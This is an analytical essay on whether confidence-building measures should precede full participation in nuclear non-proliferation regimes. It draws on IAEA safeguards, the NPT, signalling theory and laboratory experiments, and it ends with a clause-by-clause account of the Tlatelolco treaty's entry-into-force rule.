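# Confidence-building measures before full participation in non-proliferation regimes, and the same question for AI

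## The question and the terms it uses

Governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mainly through treaties and inspections, and a treaty does the least good when the state its members worry about most stays out of it. An outside state is one that matters to a regime's purpose but has not accepted its obligations. The other states can take smaller steps in the meantime, such as hotlines, advance notice of military exercises or regional talks, or they can withhold those steps until it joins. Governments face the same choice with military and frontier AI, except that there is no agreed regime to join.

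The nuclear version of this dispute has lasted for decades in the Middle East. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. In the agency's July report on the region (IAEA, 2025), Director General Rafael Grossi described a "long-standing and fundamental difference of views". Israel holds that inspections cannot be considered apart from stable regional security conditions, and that they belong in a regional security dialogue within a wider peace process. The region's other states answer that there is "no automatic sequence" that requires a peace settlement before inspections of all states' nuclear activities, and that such inspections would themselves help to bring peace. Grossi reported that he had made no further progress. That September the agency's General Conference again adopted Egypt's resolution on the subject,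 with 120 states in favour (Ahram Online, *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt's resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East*, 2025).

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, by which states reduce mistrust or the risk of accidental conflict. The standard examples come from Cold War Europe, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact both held exercises large enough to look like the start of an invasion. To reduce that fear, states agreed in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975 to notify all the other participating states at least 21 days before a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops, and to give its purpose, the forces taking part, the area and the likely dates. The Act did not restrict the manoeuvres themselves. Notification rested on "a voluntary basis", and each host decided whom to invite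 to watch.

Eleven years later, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) tightened the arrangement among thirty-five states. It raised the notice period to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. It also gave any participant that doubted another's compliance the right to inspect a specified area. The other state had to reply to a request within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four within 36, and it could not delay the visit by disputing the reasons for the request. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and military installations and other sensitive points could stay closed. The commitments were politically but not legally binding.

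CBMs serve different purposes. Incident measures, such as hotlines, help manage accidents. Transparency measures, such as notification and observers, reveal intentions or capabilities. Constraint measures limit what a state may do. Stockholm also included some of these, barring any participant from holding an exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless it had told the others by 15 November two calendar years earlier. None of these measures required any state to give up weapons, which is probably a good part of why the two alliances could agree to them.

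### Full-scope and item-specific safeguards

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on nuclear material and facilities. Full-scope safeguards, also called comprehensive safeguards, cover all the nuclear material in a state and follow a fixed order. The state brings an agreement with the IAEA into force and submits a declaration, an initial report listing all its nuclear material. A national authority then keeps accounts of what comes in, what goes out and what each plant should hold, and reports the changes. IAEA inspectors visit to compare these accounts with the material. They take measurements, and they use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits. At the end of the year, the IAEA reports what it can conclude about the country.

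For states that give its inspectors the widest access, the IAEA estimates how long each possible route to weapons material would take. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts the routes into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Inspectors check more often and more intensively on shorter routes and on those that run through sensitive material such as separated plutonium.

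The weak point is the state's own declaration, because its accounts can balance perfectly while it runs a second programme that it never declared. Inspectors found such programmes in the 1990s. The remedy was the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state gives more information and opens more places to inspectors. For 31 states with full-scope safeguards but without a protocol, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that their declared material remained in peaceful activities. It reached the same conclusion for another 61 states, where it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

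Item-specific safeguards cover only the facilities, materials or equipment that an agreement names, often because a foreign supplier insisted on inspection as a condition of sale. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements of this type, and the IAEA's yearly conclusion for them covers only the named items. A government can make warheads at a site that no agreement mentions while inspectors accurately report that its safeguarded reactor has served peaceful purposes all year. An outside state may therefore be telling the truth when it says it already has IAEA inspectors on its soil, without easing its neighbours' main worry.

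### The NPT, the zones and the states outside

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its 191 members into two classes. Five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to others or help others to get them. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts full-scope safeguards under Article III. In return, as Anadolu's *EXPLAINER* sets out, members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all of them to pursue negotiations towards disarmament.

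Many non-nuclear members think the nuclear five have not met their obligations under the treaty. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI, and reports that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. This matters to whether confidence-building should come before full participation, because a state asked to join the NPT is being asked to join it in its present condition.

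A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states ban nuclear weapons among themselves by treaty and accept verification. Five zones cover inhabited regions: Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. They go further than the NPT in a few respects. Several NATO members read the NPT as letting a non-nuclear state host an ally's nuclear weapons if the ally keeps control of them, but a zone treaty bans nuclear weapons from its parties' territory. Each zone also has its own regional system for handling complaints and a protocol in which the nuclear-weapon states can promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

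The zones' inspection requirements mostly match the NPT's. According to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), all five zones rely on full-scope safeguards "equivalent in scope and effect" to the NPT's, and the Central Asian treaty also requires an additional protocol. A state that objects to the NPT can therefore legally commit to the same inspections through a zone treaty.

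India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT. North Korea joined but left in January 2003, though some membership counts still include it. Типовий Київ's *Ядерні держави світу*, a Ukrainian survey that draws on the SIPRI Yearbook, estimates that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 (though it neither confirms nor denies having any) and North Korea 50 to 60. South Sudan has not joined either, as صدى البلد's *صناعة المتفجرات.. الطاقة الذرية تكشف مفاجأة بشأن المنشآت النووية في الهند وباكستان* notes, but it has no nuclear weapons and its absence does not affect any region's security.

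The 1967 cut-off permanently excludes the four armed states from the nuclear-weapon class, so they could join only as non-nuclear members. They would have to give up their arsenals and open all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Under "join first", such a state would have to make its largest concession at the start.

### Three views of the order

Participation first is the view that the outside state must join, or accept full-scope safeguards, before other measures go ahead. At the think tank TRENDS MENA, speaker Al Jabri called treaty accession and comprehensive safeguards a "prerequisite" for a Middle East zone. Confidence first is the view that political relations and limited measures must improve before anyone can expect the outside state to join. Israel takes this view. In the parallel approach, limited measures and negotiations on full participation proceed together, and neither is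 a condition for the other.

According to Grossi's report, the other Middle Eastern states deny that peace must come first. They therefore reject confidence first, but this does not commit them to participation first, because supporters of the parallel approach could also hold that view. Their support for the General Conference resolution, which calls on every state in the region to accept full-scope safeguards "forthwith", puts them closer to participation first.

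Confidence first and participation first are also different kinds of claim, which may be why their supporters so often fail to address each other's arguments. Confidence first is largely a forecast that a state will not join while it feels threatened, whereas participation first is largely a rule about what the others should offer, and when. Someone could accept both, believing that the outside state won't join until relations improve and that nobody should improve relations until it joins, but governments that act on both beliefs reach a deadlock.

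A recent example of the parallel approach comes from outside the Middle East. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an entry-into-force condition, a rule stating who must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. Nine of the required states, including China, Russia and the United States, have still not ratified. Kimball reports that at the 2026 review conference the American delegation joined those of Britain and France, which have ratified, in endorsing talks on CBMs for monitoring nuclear tests, to take effect before the treaty does. Joint statements are easy to issue, and this one endorsed talks without starting any. The states that set up the existing zones also seem to have combined the two tracks. At an IAEA forum in 2011, their representatives recalled long negotiations that had to deal with confidence-building, non-proliferation and transparency.

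### What "participation" can mean

A state can participate by attending talks, signing a treaty or accepting verification. People who argue about whether confidence-building measures should come before full participation often conflate these, but states do one without the others.

Attendance commits a state to very little. Israel, Egypt, Syria and five other Mediterranean countries contributed to the Stockholm conference although they were not participating states, and its measures did not bind them. Attendance is still the only form of participation that a CBM requires, since a state that never attends talks cannot agree to any notification measure.

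A state can join the NPT without being subject to verification. In mid-2025, three non-nuclear members had yet to bring a safeguards agreement into force. One was Somalia, whose agreement had been approved by the IAEA's board that June but not yet signed. Another thirteen states had full-scope agreements in force, but with an old form of exemption for countries with very little nuclear material. This exemption suspends both the requirement to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify, and the IAEA now declines to draw any conclusion about these thirteen states. These are mostly paperwork problems in countries with almost no nuclear activity, so they matter more as a reason to define "full participation" carefully than as a danger.

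Iran is the serious case. It has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and has a full-scope safeguards agreement, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported in September that it had not let inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed, including its three enrichment plants. Iran may also leave the treaty. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explained this clause in October, as Iranian legislators prepared to consider withdrawal. According to Вестник Кавказа's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*, a senior member of parliament said that parliament could quickly pass the necessary law once the country's leadership decided to leave, while the foreign ministry's spokesman said that Iran had made no such decision.

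If participation means signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran participates and Israel does not. If it means giving inspectors access to the most important sites, neither currently participates, because Israel never agreed to that access and Iran agreed but has stopped providing it. Anyone who wants to delay other measures until a state participates has to say which meaning they intend.

### When safeguards are themselves a confidence-building measure

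The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. The General Conference resolution behind Grossi's report describes full-scope safeguards as "an important confidence-building measure among all States in the region". Three paragraphs later, it calls for "confidence-building and verification measures", as if the two were separate. Under the first wording, an outside state takes a CBM by accepting full-scope safeguards. The two halves of the question then overlap, because "build confidence first" and "join first" could both mean "let the inspectors in".

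Calling full-scope safeguards a confidence-building measure (CBM) is partly justified, because inspections do reassure neighbours when they work, and Grossi's report treats the wide membership of the NPT in the Middle East as a step in creating confidence. But the usage also suits one side of the dispute, because it lets a government say that it favours confidence-building and still ask for the whole concession at once. Israel's argument depends on a narrower sense, in which CBMs stop short of full-scope safeguards and a state can take them while its nuclear programme stays closed. The question of whether CBMs or full-scope safeguards come first has an answer only in that narrower sense.

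## How small steps change what states believe about each other

Small steps taken before a state joins a non-proliferation regime can change what it believes about its neighbours, or make conflict less likely whatever it believes. Most of the theory is about belief and starts from what political scientists call the security dilemma. A state that only wants to be safe buys weapons. Its neighbour can't tell whether they are for defence or attack, so it buys some too, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. A state outside the regime with a closed nuclear programme may only want to be safe, or it may have aims that its neighbours would be right to fear. The neighbours can't tell which, and the state has the same difficulty judging them.

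### Osgood and the arms race in reverse

The psychologist Charles Osgood told a student group at Harvard that every Cold War move provoked a matching military reaction and a "psychological mirror image" on the other side, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He proposed that conciliatory steps might be reciprocated too. In a 1962 book he called this method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

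Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine sympathetic to the idea, lists Osgood's six rules. The state that goes first takes larger risks only as its rival reciprocates. It spreads its steps across different fields, such as science, trade and disarmament, and keeps the next one unpredictable. It must sincerely want to reduce tension, because Osgood expected a rival to notice insincerity soon. It announces each step publicly before carrying it out and invites the rival to respond in some form. Finally, it keeps going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing, whereas a negotiator would normally wait for something in return.

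The usual example is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, by one magazine's account, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of Kennedy's speech the two sides had agreed to install a hotline. The thaw had stalled by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the approach had worked too well, because Soviet initiatives were putting Washington under pressure to match them while West Germany objected and an election approached.

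This is weak evidence for GRIT itself. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of the method until many years later. Bidgood, in an article on reviving GRIT, notes that the guide to Kennedy's papers lists a copy of Osgood's book that someone had sent in, but this is little evidence that Kennedy followed it. The Cuban missile crisis had also just given both governments a strong reason to reduce tensions.

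Osgood assumed that the rival was hostile largely because it was afraid, and that it would reciprocate once it had less to fear. Under GRIT, a state can tell a frightened rival from a predatory one only by watching what it does next. Bidgood cites a related objection by Nicholas Wheeler, that a rival that reciprocates small steps may still cheat when higher stakes make cheating more tempting. Osgood seems to have seen the danger, since his revised 1980 list of ten criteria put far more weight on protecting the state that goes first.

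### Kydd and costly signals

A 1965 article on the method was titled *Unilateral Initiatives: A Strategy in Search of a Theory*. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), later supplied a theory based on game theory. It shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. They do this through costly signals, which are actions that a hostile state would find too risky to fake.

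Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model in a simple form. Each of two states is either peaceful or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. Both decide at the same moment whether to cooperate, with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | If it is peaceful | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
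| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by not cooperating, whatever the other state does. For a peaceful state, the choice depends on trust, which Kydd defines as the probability *t* that the other is peaceful too. If peaceful states cooperate and hostile ones don't, a peaceful state's average payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from not cooperating, so it cooperates only when *t* is above one half. A more vulnerable state needs more trust. If its payoff from being exploited were −1.5 instead of −1, the threshold would rise to 0.6.

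Kydd then adds an earlier round, in which the two states play the same game for different stakes. If those stakes are very low, a hostile state will cooperate too, because it gives up little and can exploit the other side later. If they are very high and trust is low, even a peaceful state won't take the risk. Between these extremes, only peaceful states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is peaceful. Kydd argues that such a range exists however low trust is. Being exploited hurts both types equally, but only a hostile state passes up a gain by cooperating, so a peaceful state will always accept somewhat higher stakes.

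The range can be very narrow, though. With the payoffs above and trust below one half, the first-round stakes must be at least 2*t* times those of the second round to deter a hostile state from pretending to be peaceful, and no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times to keep a peaceful state willing. At a trust of one third, the ratio can be anywhere from about 0.67 to 2. At one tenth, it must be between 0.20 and 0.25, and no foreign ministry can size a troop withdrawal that precisely. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, call this the "Goldilocks problem". Kydd seems to have shown that they are wrong in principle, but very suspicious governments could still miss the range in practice.

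The model also assumes that states update their beliefs rationally, that both sides understand what each type would lose by taking a step, and that a state's type stays the same. The last assumption is doubtful wherever an election or a coup could replace the government that sent the signal. Building confidence first can work only if the outside state is staying out because of fear. If it wants nuclear weapons for prestige, or to dominate its neighbours, reassurance won't persuade it to join.

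### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an outside state will accept full-scope safeguards only if it thinks its neighbour is peaceful with probability at least 0.6, and that it starts at 0.4. The neighbour takes a cheap measure, such as declaring that it has no hostile intentions. Peaceful neighbours would do this 95% of the time and hostile ones 90%. Bayes' rule gives the new belief. It divides the probability that the neighbour is peaceful and takes the measure by the probability that it takes the measure at all:

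(0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90) = 0.38 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.41

The declaration has changed almost nothing. Now suppose that the neighbour instead pulls its tanks back from the border, which peaceful neighbours would do 90% of the time and hostile ones only 30%:

(0.4 × 0.90) ÷ (0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30) = 0.36 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.67

That is enough for the outside state to accept safeguards. Peaceful neighbours are slightly less likely to take the demanding measure than the easy one, but the demanding measure reveals more about a neighbour because peaceful neighbours are three times as likely as hostile ones to take it. Peaceful and hostile neighbours are almost equally likely to take the easy measure.

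Refusing is more informative. If the neighbour won't even make the declaration, the outside state's belief falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If it won't move the tanks, the belief falls to about 0.09. Some routine courtesies between rivals may be worth keeping mainly because dropping them would be alarming.

A long series of measures that demand little sacrifice, such as declarations, is probably a poor substitute for one that demands a lot, because a hostile state that would fake the first would probably fake the rest. Fifteen declarations would raise the belief that a state is peaceful to 0.6 if each counted as fresh evidence, but the real gain would be much smaller. The number of neighbours also matters. If three neighbours each pulled back their tanks and the outside state judged them separately, it would put the chance that all three were peaceful at only about 0.30.

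### How people respond to signals in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. They paired the players at random, gave each a peaceful or hostile set of payoffs, and told each only that the other had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being peaceful. After a first round at varying stakes, the players guessed each other's type for 50 cents and then played a second round for up to a dollar.

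The signals worked roughly as Kydd expected. Peaceful players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves at the highest stakes but less than 60% at the lowest, because so many hostile players pretended to be peaceful when the stakes were low. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

The players cooperated much less than the model predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. When players began with a one-third chance that the other was peaceful, pairs who were both peaceful still failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. On Kydd's account, low initial trust should not matter as long as the stakes are right, but in the laboratory it mattered a lot. That is a problem for building confidence first, because an outside state and its neighbours usually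 start from low trust. Students playing for a dollar differ greatly from governments, though. Real rivals can exchange signals for years instead of once, which might help, but they may also have fought wars, which no laboratory can reproduce.

### Which measures work without trust

Measures for handling incidents, such as hotlines, need the least trust. Two governments that are each certain the other is hostile can still want to avoid an unintended war, and a hotline lets one of them explain that a missile launch was a test. Neither has to change its beliefs about the other's aims for this to work. Notification of planned activities has a similar basis. Ling (2012) argues in *Confidence-building measures* that such agreements depend on a trade-off between what a state could gain by exploiting them and the harm an accident would do to it.

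Some measures to prevent incidents have survived very bad relations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still do. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement, although neither has joined the NPT.

In 1972, the Americans and Soviets agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea between their ships and aircraft. Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The agreement may not account for the whole drop, since this is only a before-and-after count and 1972 was also a high point of détente. It also did not prevent the Black Sea "bumping" incident off Crimea in 1988.

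Transparency measures work by changing what states believe about each other, but the change may be narrow. Notice of a military exercise can persuade a neighbour that this month's tank movements are not an invasion without changing its opinion of the other government. To change that opinion, the government has to reveal something that a hostile one would want to hide.

Constraint measures can work in both ways. If two armies withdraw from a strip of land and each can check that the other has gone, a surprise attack becomes harder whatever either side intends. Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist who studies ceasefires, says in Good Authority's *What is a ceasefire?* that separating troops makes accidents less likely, and that even an accident can restart a war where mistrust is high. Darilek (1998) describes a similar aim in Europe, where states wanted "firebreaks" that would guarantee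 at least a pause before fighting began. A constraint can also be a costly signal, because a state planning an attack gives up more by accepting it than one that was not.

In *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues rank agreements on a five-level scale by how much they expect each to build confidence. The levels, from lowest to highest, are: (1) a single exchange of information, (2) a single limit on behaviour, (3) regular exchanges of information, (4) regular limits with verification, and (5) joint defence or foreign policy. The 1991 agreement under which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities is at level four, and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is at level three. Because the scale measures how much a state gives up to send a signal, it probably undervalues hotlines and similar measures, which are useful even when they signal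 nothing.

The difference matters for the order of steps. A government can defend a hotline with an outside state on the grounds that it makes an accidental war less likely, without claiming that it will lead to full-scope safeguards. In the example above, a hotline that both peaceful and hostile neighbours would willingly install leaves the estimate at about 0.4. Confidence can grow only after a step that would hurt a hostile state more than a peaceful one.

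### Exploitation, exposure and delay

A hostile rival can exploit the same sacrifice that makes a signal believable. A state that pulls its tanks back from the border has fewer there if it has misjudged its neighbour. Osgood proposed starting with small steps and raising the risk only as the rival responded, while Kydd proposes choosing stakes that a peaceful state could withstand losing. Gorbachev limited his risk by setting an end date. In July 1985 he announced a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests that would run from August until January, and continue after that only if the United States stopped testing too.

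Such precautions also weaken the signal. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) studied three American and Soviet initiatives, including Gorbachev's. They conclude that steps are more likely to draw a response if they require a sacrifice and are hard to reverse. A five-month moratorium does not meet these conditions. A state can therefore keep the risk small, but removing it entirely would defeat the step's purpose. Bidgood and Revill also advise discussing a step privately with the rival before announcing it, so that the rival does not dismiss it as propaganda. This advice is in tension with Osgood's rule that a rival should not be able to predict the next step.

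Transparency may also expose the weaker side. A strong state loses little by revealing where its forces are, but a weak one may depend on its enemies not knowing how few weapons it has or where it keeps them. Bernauer and colleagues accept that useful disclosure should make the sender more vulnerable, since any state could make a disclosure that carried no risk. But then a weak state may refuse to disclose because it is weak, and its neighbours may wrongly conclude that it is hostile.

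This also reduces what they learn if it agrees. Suppose peaceful neighbours in the earlier example were so exposed that they took the costly measure only 45% of the time, while hostile ones still took it 30% of the time. The outside state's belief would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, which is not enough. States can limit what inspectors see, as the Stockholm measures did, or let each side offer something different. Bidgood and Revill note that parallel unilateral steps let states with unequal forces choose measures that suit their circumstances. Both approaches work better for troop movements than for a secret arsenal, where the closed site is the one the neighbours want to see.

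States can also use talks to gain time. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Short of a Ceasefire* describes Russia as willing to negotiate over Ukraine without preconditions while showing no interest in stopping the fighting. This example suggests that agreeing to talk commits a state to little, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The danger comes when the other side makes concessions in return, such as lifting sanctions or delaying its own defences. The centre suggests negotiating a ceasefire and a political settlement simultaneously but separately. In the meantime, it suggests limited steps, such as pauses in the fighting to repair infrastructure, which are useful even if the talks fail.

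Delay can also help the honest side. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that unilateral steps may never lead to a negotiated agreement, but can still gain time and make a tense period more predictable. How much this answers the objection depends on what happens in the meantime. If the outside state is producing weapons material in a closed plant, its stock grows with each month of talks, and its neighbours have good reason to want a deadline.

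### What research on real agreements has found

It is hard to measure whether CBMs work because governments often adopt them when relations are already improving, so the calm that follows might have come anyway. A publication of the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung quotes the observation that arms control matters only around a certain level of tension, "above which it is impossible and beneath which it is unnecessary". If so, rivals with CBMs may fare better than rivals without them partly because they were less hostile to begin with.

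The same problem affects research on treaties in general. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) points out that the conditions that lead states to sign a treaty also affect how they behave afterwards. To show that the treaty made a difference, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agree that this selection bias is real, but reply that a treaty can both attract states that would have behaved well anyway and restrain them further, so evidence of the first effect does not rule out the second.

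Bernauer and colleagues collected 303 agreements and organisations that they count as CBMs, among 125 pairs of rival states between 1945 and 2006. They expect rivals to adopt more CBMs than other states do, because rivals need them more. They used the texts of the agreements to score how effective each CBM ought to be, so the dataset alone cannot show whether any of them worked. It also leaves out informal and unilateral steps, which make up most of what Osgood recommended.

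The European record is mixed. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024), a study of the Cold War measures, finds that military exercises remained a source of conflict despite them. Bidgood and Revill's historical cases also suggest that much depends on circumstances, including whether the two sides are at similar stages of modernising their weapons. They think nuclear initiatives are less likely to draw a response now, because the nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. They acknowledge that three cases support only tentative conclusions.

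The best evidence that agreements have an effect of their own comes from ceasefires. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) estimated the risk of renewed fighting over time after wars between states. She controlled for other influences on that risk, including how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Even with these controls, stronger agreements made peace last longer. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted.

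In these cases, selection may even bias the comparison in the opposite direction. In *Peace Time*, Fortna finds that states usually put more effort into peace-building where peace is hardest to keep, so a simple comparison would make strong agreements look less effective than they are. But her results don't transfer easily to an outside state and its neighbours. The measures she studied are much more substantial than an exchange of notifications, and most of them could work by making attacks and accidents less likely, without either side coming to trust the other. A thirty-year ceasefire would count as a success in her data even if each government believed throughout that the other was hostile and neither allowed inspections of its nuclear material.

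## The Latin American zone and its rule for starting without every state

The Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America the first inhabited nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its negotiators, who met in Mexico City between 1965 and 1967, had to decide whether the zone could start while important states stayed out. They let each willing state bind itself at once, without requiring anyone to trust the states outside. For a quarter of a century, those states included Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes.

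### The argument over when to begin

Brazil proposed the zone at the UN General Assembly in September 1962. A few weeks later the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, which made the idea much more urgent. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced that they were ready to sign a regional ban. Twenty-one states eventually joined the commission that drafted the treaty, under the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles.

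By then Brazil's aims had changed. Wrobel (2017), in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, traces the change to the military coup of March 1964. The new government wanted freedom to develop nuclear technology. It also thought the region would get nothing in return for giving up a means of defence unless the nuclear powers promised not to attack it with nuclear weapons.

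In his Nobel lecture, *The Latin American Nuclear-Weapon Free Zone*, García Robles (1982) recalled that two positions had emerged by April 1966. One group, led by Mexico, wanted the treaty to take effect between states as they ratified it, which was the usual practice. The treaty's agency would start work after eleven ratifications, a majority of the commission's 21 members. The other group, led by Brazil, wanted the treaty to take effect only once every state in the region had joined, the outside powers had signed up to two protocols, and safeguards agreements with the IAEA were in place. The commission could not choose, so it sent governments both versions.

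Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* (2017), an essay by the historian Ryan Musto, gives each side's main argument. Brazil argued that the missile crisis had shown how one country could endanger the whole region. Mexico replied that it was unrealistic to expect every state to accept such unfamiliar controls immediately. Brazil had a point. Cuba was the only country in the region that had hosted nuclear weapons, so a ban that left it out would not have prevented the crisis that made the zone seem necessary. But waiting for Cuba also postponed Brazil's own obligations, possibly for ever, and it is hard to tell how much that mattered to the generals.

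Cuba refused to attend. In October 1963, its delegate at the United Nations had set the conditions that American forces leave the Guantánamo base and that the zone include Puerto Rico, the other American territories in the Caribbean and the Panama Canal. Cuba raised similar objections in a letter to García Robles in July 1966 and also complained about American "aggressive policies". Wrobel thinks that Fidel Castro was trying to make any agreement impossible. That may be right, but Cuba had survived an American-backed invasion in 1961 and had reason to object to a ban that left American bases alone.

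Argentina cared most about what the treaty would forbid. Like Brazil, it wanted the right to carry out "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers then hoped to use for large excavations. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1510th Meeting* (1967), the Argentine delegate called the treaty's provisions on peaceful nuclear energy a "fundamental pre-condition" for a fair balance between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. He also hoped the outside powers would sign the protocols.

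The negotiators settled the dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions with ambiguous wording. Article 18 permits them if they comply with the rest of the treaty, which bans any nuclear explosive with characteristics suited to war. Mexico read this as permission for a technology that did not exist, but Argentina and Brazil read it as a right they could already use.

### Article 28, clause by clause

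The starting rule was harder, and García Robles (1967), in *El Tratado de Tlatelolco*, described it as a problem that had seemed impossible to solve. A drafting committee produced a compromise on 28 December 1966, and Musto credits the idea to Chile. The compromise became Article 28 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), a copy of which is hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

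The first paragraph gave Brazil what it wanted. It set four entry-into-force conditions:

1. Every eligible state that existed when the treaty opened for signature must ratify it, apart from those that a separate clause on territorial disputes kept out.
2. Every outside country with territory in the zone must ratify Protocol I, which applies the ban to that territory. These countries were Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States.
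3. Every power with nuclear weapons must ratify Protocol II, under which it respects the zone and promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.
4. The parties must conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

The second paragraph, as Mexico wanted, let any signatory waive these conditions "wholly or in part", either when it ratified or later. A state that waived all of them was bound from the day it deposited its declaration, and a state that waived only some was bound once the rest were met. A government could, for example, stop waiting for Cuba but still insist on promises from the nuclear powers. A state could also ratify without waiving any conditions, and it would then be listed as having ratified but have no obligations under the treaty.

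The waiver also let a state accept the ban before it had a safeguards agreement. Under the four conditions, these agreements had to exist before the treaty bound anyone. A state that waived the conditions had 180 days from ratification to open talks with the IAEA and normally another 18 months to bring an agreement into force. Mexico signed its agreement in September 1968, just under a year after ratifying.

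The third paragraph set the threshold of eleven states. Once the treaty bound that many, Mexico had to call them together to create the treaty's supervisory agency, OPANAL (the initials of its Spanish name). The ban itself needed no minimum number of states.

The fourth paragraph applied if a new nuclear power emerged after the treaty had taken effect throughout the zone. Only a state that had never waived the third condition could then ask to suspend the treaty for itself until the new power ratified Protocol II.

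The four conditions still mattered to states that had waived them. Until all four were met, the zone covered only the territory, territorial waters and airspace of the states already bound. Afterwards it would also cover large areas of the Atlantic and Pacific, which gave members a reason to bring in the remaining states. Members could also leave more quickly while the conditions were unmet. Withdrawing from the treaty took three months, but a state could cancel its waiver and be free of the ban on the day it gave notice.

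### Two starting dates and five different paths

Some accounts date the treaty's entry into force to April 1968 and others to April 1969. Verdragenbank's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists dates that explain the difference. Mexico ratified and waived the conditions in September 1967, but a treaty with one party creates no obligations between states. El Salvador became the second party on 22 April 1968. Barbados became the eleventh on 25 April 1969, which triggered the creation of the agency.

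Musto gives the later date and says the treaty needed eleven states before it could formally exist. Article 28 does not support this, and ten states were already bound when Barbados joined. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the rule, because a treaty that needs eleven members can still fail if only ten join.

The same database shows how differently the rule worked for five states:

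| State | Signed | Ratified | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 14 February 1967 | 20 September 1967 | 20 September 1967 |
| Brazil | 9 May 1967 | 29 January 1968 | 30 May 1994 |
| Chile | 14 February 1967 | 9 October 1974 | 18 January 1994 |
| Argentina | 27 September 1967 | 18 January 1994 | 18 January 1994 |
| Cuba | 25 March 1995 | 23 October 2002 | 23 October 2002 |

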